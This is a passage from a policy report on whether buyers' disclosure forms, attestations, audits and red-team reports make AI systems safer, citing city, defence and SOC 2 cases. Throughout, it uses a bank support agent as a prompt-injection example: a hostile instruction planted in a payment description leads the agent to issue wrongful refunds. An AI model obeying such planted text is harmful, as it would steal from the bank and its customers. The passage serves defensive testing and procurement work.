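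The same records could help separate the rival explanations. If a publicised attack causes testing, both groups should test more in the weeks after it, whatever their deadlines. If agents are the cause, tests should cluster around when suppliers add new tools to their products. Invoices would show whether testing had become cheaper, and a vendor's release dates would show whether its customers all began scanning in the same month.

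Microsoft's decision to drop red-teaming from its supplier requirements in March 2026 makes a similar study possible. Suppliers that an outside assessor checked shortly before the change had to show evidence of red-teaming, while those checked shortly afterwards did not. Researchers could compare the two groups' test logs over the following year, excluding suppliers that could avoid the outside check because they relied on a certificate. More publicised attacks, more agents, cheaper tools and bundling should all have increased testing during that year, so none of them could explain a fall among suppliers that no longer had to show evidence. The lost requirement would be by far the most likely cause. If testing held steady, the old rule may have produced mostly documents, or other customers may still have been asking for tests.

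## Do these demands make systems safer or only produce documents?

A customer's demand makes an AI system safer only if it leads someone to find weaknesses and fix them. US cities and the Department of Defense have both relied on what suppliers write about themselves. Researchers and auditors later checked what these buyers received and found in both cases that the paperwork did not reliably show what suppliers had done, although neither buyer was asking suppliers to test their AI by attacking it.

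### What suppliers tell cities about their AI

The GovAI Coalition began as a group of US state and local governments and has grown to more than 600 public bodies. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open questions on topics such as a product's purpose, training data and performance, and suppliers can answer them however they like. In practice, suppliers have to submit the form before they can join the coalition or sell to its members.

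*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 forms that suppliers had completed by October 2025 and about 20 hours of interviews with nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

Two of the researchers scored each form from 1 (minimal) to 3 (substantive) on four topics, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology. Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, 10 the middle one and seven the highest. Answers about performance were about as bad. Twenty-one forms contained no results, and 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy without giving a figure for it. Some suppliers that did give figures left out what they had tested on. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without saying how many questions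 it had used or how hard they were.

The suppliers had several reasons to be vague. The coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed forms, so many suppliers treated the form as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs", and another answered the question about performance with the time its product saved on writing reports. Suppliers, especially small firms without legal staff, also worried that competitors would learn their methods, since anything a company sends to a US public body may become public under freedom of information laws. Some had built their product on a rented model and did not know what its developer had trained it on.

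Buyers did not always want more detail. A finance specialist at one city said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product solved the problem. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether it is accurate, so a careless supplier can pass as easily as a careful one. Agencies that want more reassurance often rely on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, which reveal little about how a supplier's AI behaves.

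The study is about disclosure in general, and the researchers did not score security testing. An empty box on the form also doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. The support agent's maker would be right to keep its red-team results off a public form, because they would show attackers which attacks work. The FactSheet may therefore be even less suited to collecting security results than to collecting accuracy figures, and its scores don't show how many suppliers test. Kuehnert and colleagues did the research with the coalition's leaders and volunteered in the coalition. Their criticism is more convincing because they had some reason to judge the form favorably.

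A city may lack the bargaining power to get better answers from a vendor by refusing to buy. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, and identified cities' lack of leverage with AI vendors as one of the problems. All seven cities used AI from outside suppliers, and five could not develop their own. The researchers found the cities through professional contacts and most were large, so the typical American city probably has even less leverage.

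The interviews also showed that staff can bypass the approval gate by acquiring free or cheap AI, which falls below the cost thresholds in city purchasing rules and so avoids the checks that normally come with a purchase. Price is a poor guide to danger, because a free assistant that reads residents' letters and can send email is as open to prompt injection as an expensive one. Cities could close this gap by basing the threshold on what a tool can access and do, as in the bank's review tiers.

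### What auditors found at defence contractors

The Department of Defense is a much more powerful customer than any city, and it made more specific demands. Since October 2016, its contracts and grants have required suppliers that hold "controlled unclassified information" (sensitive but not secret) to follow a NIST standard with 110 security requirements. These cover ordinary cybersecurity, such as passwords and virus scans. Bidders attested that they complied or would comply.

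The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) examined the security behind these attestations. Auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17, mostly because the companies did not hold controlled unclassified information on their own networks or their contracts had expired. Among the other nine, they found weak passwords, a lack of multifactor authentication, and unfixed network vulnerabilities.

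The department's contracting offices had no process for verifying that suppliers had the required controls, and they did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents, though these included stolen laptops and accidental disclosures as well as attacks.

Improvement was slow. In a 2022 audit of academic and research contractors, the DoD Office of Inspector General still recommended that officials verify multifactor authentication and the timely repair of vulnerabilities. The office's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarises five audits, including one on military AI data and technology, that covered 29 contractors. In four of the five, auditors found contractors that did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong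 passwords. In all five, they found that contracting officials had no process for verifying compliance. Twenty-four recommendations about this oversight were still open in October 2023, some of them after four years.

The auditors did not choose the 2019 sample at random, so their results cannot be used to estimate what share of all defence contractors fell short. Those that did had not necessarily lied, because the rules let a company comply with a documented plan to meet a requirement later instead of the control itself. The audits are still strong evidence that suppliers can leave even a huge customer's demand unmet for years when nobody checks. Suppliers would probably be even less likely to keep an unchecked promise to red-team an AI agent, since that is harder to inspect than a password rule.

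The government has since made false statements riskier. In October 2021 the Justice Department launched an initiative to pursue contractors that falsely attest to their cybersecurity. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty of up to $27,018 per claim as of 2023. Private citizens, such as the company's own employees, can sue on the government's behalf. By October 2023 the inspector general had supported five of these investigations, all still under way. In each, the inspector general's staff found that the contractor had not identified or fixed vulnerabilities promptly.

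The deterrent effect depends on the chance of getting caught. In the earlier worked example, the supplier came out $95,000 ahead by buying a document instead of testing. If discovery of a false statement would cost it $1 million, a 9.5% chance of discovery would cancel that advantage. But fraud law covers only false statements, and "We have a process for testing our AI against attack" may be true of a company that has never used the process. An investigator can check a specific statement, such as "We attacked version 4.2 on 3 June and fixed all six weaknesses", against the engineers' records. Buyers who want to rely on fraud law therefore need to ask specific questions.

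Under the CMMC programme, many contractors that hold controlled information will also need an outside assessment every three years. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) reported in April that contracting officers would begin requiring these assessments on 10 November 2026 and that the programme would take full effect two years later. The requirement also applies to subcontractors that handle the information. The department estimates that, at this level, 35% of its contractors will need outside certification and 2% will be able to assess themselves, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025).

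On that timetable, the first compulsory outside assessments come about ten years after the security requirements. AI buyers could avoid this delay by deciding how they will check a requirement before they impose it. A three-year cycle is also too slow for AI, because the support agent might run on a dozen different models in that time. If the department attaches its planned AI security framework under section 1513 to CMMC, it will need to check AI more often than networks.

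### The allegations against Delve

Outside assurance has its own weakness, because the supplier usually chooses and pays the assessor. Delve is a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other proof of compliance. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that it produced fake evidence, wrote conclusions for auditors who approved them without scrutiny, and skipped major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

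*Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, describes the writer as a former Delve client. It also reports that Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Kubinec (2026), in *Greenboard raises $15.5 million to keep compliance from slowing down business*, a Fortune article about a different company, mentions in one sentence that Delve has faced allegations of cutting corners. A newsletter from Inc. lists Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x among the clients that announced they were moving to competitors. All three sell AI products, so their customers may have relied on Delve-assisted reports when deciding whether to buy them.

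Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that Delve does not issue compliance reports. According to Delve, licensed and independent auditors test the controls and issue the reports, and customers can choose their own auditor. Delve says its pre-written policies and board minutes are templates that customers must review and edit, and that reports have similar wording because every company works from the same standards. Its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" in a video on 3 April.

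The coverage confirms that Delve has been accused, that it rejects the accusation and that some clients have left, but not that any report was false. A client with a doubtful report may also have good security. Scape, one of the clients, says in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls "exist and operate independently of Delve". If the allegations were true, though, some clients would be victims too, because they would have paid for a report, believed it and remained unaware of gaps that a real audit would have found.

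Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, because honest auditors working from the same standard would also produce it. Identical tests and sample sizes for very different companies would be harder to explain. The AICPA, the accountants' body that oversees SOC reporting in the United States, now wants reviewers of accounting firms to look for this. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), a reviewer who sees warning signs may compare about five of a firm's SOC 2 engagements, because one file often isn't enough to expose the problem. The article doesn't name Delve.

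Auditors were worried about SOC 2 before anyone accused Delve. In *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy that February, they complain that software vendors promise compliance within weeks or even hours and pressure accounting firms to cut corners. One of them, Terry O'Brien of Schellman, describes reports that are identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with the cheap providers, so it has a motive to disparage them, but the AICPA's new guidance suggests that the problem is real.

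These accusations and complaints concern ordinary security reports, not red-team tests of AI. But a firm might get away with a worthless red-team report more easily. Accountants who sign a SOC 2 report need a licence, follow a professional standard and undergo peer review, while anyone can set up an AI red-teaming firm. The bank could apply the AICPA's method itself. If it receives red-team reports on several suppliers from the same tester, it can compare them to see whether the attacks vary with the product.

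### How an honest test report can mislead

Suppose a competent firm attacks the support agent and writes an accurate report. The bank can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

| True statement in the report | What may still be wrong | What the bank could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| No attack through the chat window succeeded | The testers never put an instruction in a payment description | Every route by which strangers' text reaches the agent, and which routes the testers tried |
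| All 500 standard attack prompts failed | The supplier hardened the agent against those particular prompts | Attacks that the testers wrote for this agent |
| The agent passed in March | It has run on a different model since June | The model, tools and permissions in the test, and a retest of the current version |
| The testers reported eight weaknesses | Engineers have fixed three | The status of each weakness, and the result when testers repeated the attack |

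A supplier often has good reason to test only part of a system, since it may want to save money or may not control every part. But the sales team misleads the buyer when it describes a test of the chat window as a test of "the product". If the supplier sends only a one-page summary, the bank can't tell that the rest of the product wasn't tested.

Packaged attack prompts are cheap to run and good at catching old weaknesses that have come back. But they may include nothing like the instruction a thief would write after learning how a particular agent handles disputed payments.

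An agent can withstand a long series of test attacks and still be vulnerable. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of making the agent issue a wrongful refund. About 37% of tests with 200 attempts would then find no failures (0.995²⁰⁰), but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts would have an over 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). This calculation treats attempts as independent, whereas a skilled attacker learns from each failure and needs fewer attempts. Good monitoring, however, may catch the attacker long before the thousandth attempt. The bank should therefore ask how many attempts the testers made as well as how many succeeded.

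Reports also go out of date quickly. If a supplier changes models every three months and orders one test a year, right after a change, the report describes the live version for only three months. For the other nine, the supplier can still truthfully tell customers that an outside firm has tested its agent within the past 12 months.

The bank also has to judge the tester. If it has no specialists, it could start from OWASP's criteria for choosing AI red-teaming providers. It should find out whether the tester can attack the tools, data sources and permissions around a model, and whether the tester will write attacks specifically for the product. The bank would probably learn more from a redacted report for another client than from a list of the tester's certificates.

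Experts still see a need for better ways to test AI security and check companies' claims about it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports the views of more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and civil society on what would most improve AI security. They ranked developing protocols to audit and verify the security of AI companies and systems seventh for importance, and creating specifications for rigorous red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. They probably wouldn't have ranked these so highly if they thought existing methods were good enough. A contract that only requires "independent verification" of AI security therefore leaves a lot for the two sides to argue about.

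Some of the paper's contributors would profit from its advice, according to its conflict-of-interest statement. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and auditing to AI developers and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and own part of it. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. According to the statement, several recommendations, including both of those above, could expand Irregular's market. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring AI agents.

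RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, showed this statement to independent reviewers and asked them whether the method or recommendations favoured the companies involved. Most surveys about AI testing have taken less care, but the review does not remove Irregular's interest.

### How buyers can get more than a document

One reply to these criticisms, and the view Kuehnert and colleagues themselves take, is that a form is only meant to start a conversation. A privacy specialist at one city recalled a supplier that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship with us". When another supplier writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", a city can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. A buyer of the support agent could ask for a demonstration in which the buyer's own staff write the hostile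 instruction. A demonstration would also ease some of the suppliers' worries about publishing their methods, because they wouldn't have to write those methods down.

The interviews are reasonable evidence that a good relationship can get suppliers to share more. The researchers did not measure attacks, or compare agencies that followed up on the form with those that only filed it, so their study cannot show whether the conversations made any product safer. They advise the coalition not to base its planned quality certification on the form alone, and suggest adding independent audits, trial runs or system tests. A conversation seems most useful for deciding which products need those tests.

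Outside assessment is a stronger remedy because it makes lying riskier. The defence audits partly support this, because auditors who inspected contractors' systems found missing controls that the contractors' attestations had not revealed. But finding a missing control does not by itself prevent an attack. It will also be hard to judge CMMC by the number of incidents contractors report, because reports could rise if newly certified companies detect attacks they would previously have missed.

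The Delve allegations and the complaints about rushed SOC 2 reports concern the assessor's incentives, which buyers could influence. A bank, for example, could choose the red-teaming firm itself, or pick one at random from an approved list, and bill the supplier. The tester would then have less reason to please the supplier. Small buyers could not insist on this alone, but a group such as the GovAI Coalition might be able to.

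Buyers can also run the tests themselves, as the GSA clause allows federal agencies to do. Blue41's test of Bunq's assistant found a weakness that the bank probably would not have learned about from a questionnaire, and fixing it makes at least one real attack harder. But one case is not enough to tell how much testing by buyers reduces successful attacks.

Cost is the main obstacle. Few of the cities that cannot develop their own AI could run a good red team. If a thorough test costs $150,000, as in the worked example, 100 members of the coalition could share one for $1,500 each. Each city would still need to check its own settings, because one city may let the agent issue refunds while another uses it only to answer questions about opening hours.

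Finally, a contract can require a new test after each change to the model, tools or data sources, so that reports don't go out of date. Retesting can also produce better evidence than the other remedies because it measures how often attacks succeed. For example, if 40 of 200 attacks worked before the supplier hardened the agent and four of the same 200 work afterwards, the success rate has fallen from 20% to 2%.

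This apparent tenfold improvement may only mean that the engineers blocked those 200 attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. Testers can check by keeping another 100 attacks secret from the engineers. If 20 of the secret attacks worked before the hardening and 15 still do, the agent has improved much less than tenfold. The testers would need to write new secret attacks from time to time, since engineers learn about old ones as they defend against them.

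These test results don't show how many real crimes will succeed, because attackers may try something that no tester thought of. They also don't reflect one of the best forms of hardening, which is limiting the damage an attack can do. If the supplier limits the agent to refunds of $50, the success rate may not change, but a thief who used to get $5,000 from one successful attack would now need 100. The contract should therefore have testers record how much damage each successful attack could do, and let the bank switch off refunds if either the success rate or the damage rises above an agreed limit.
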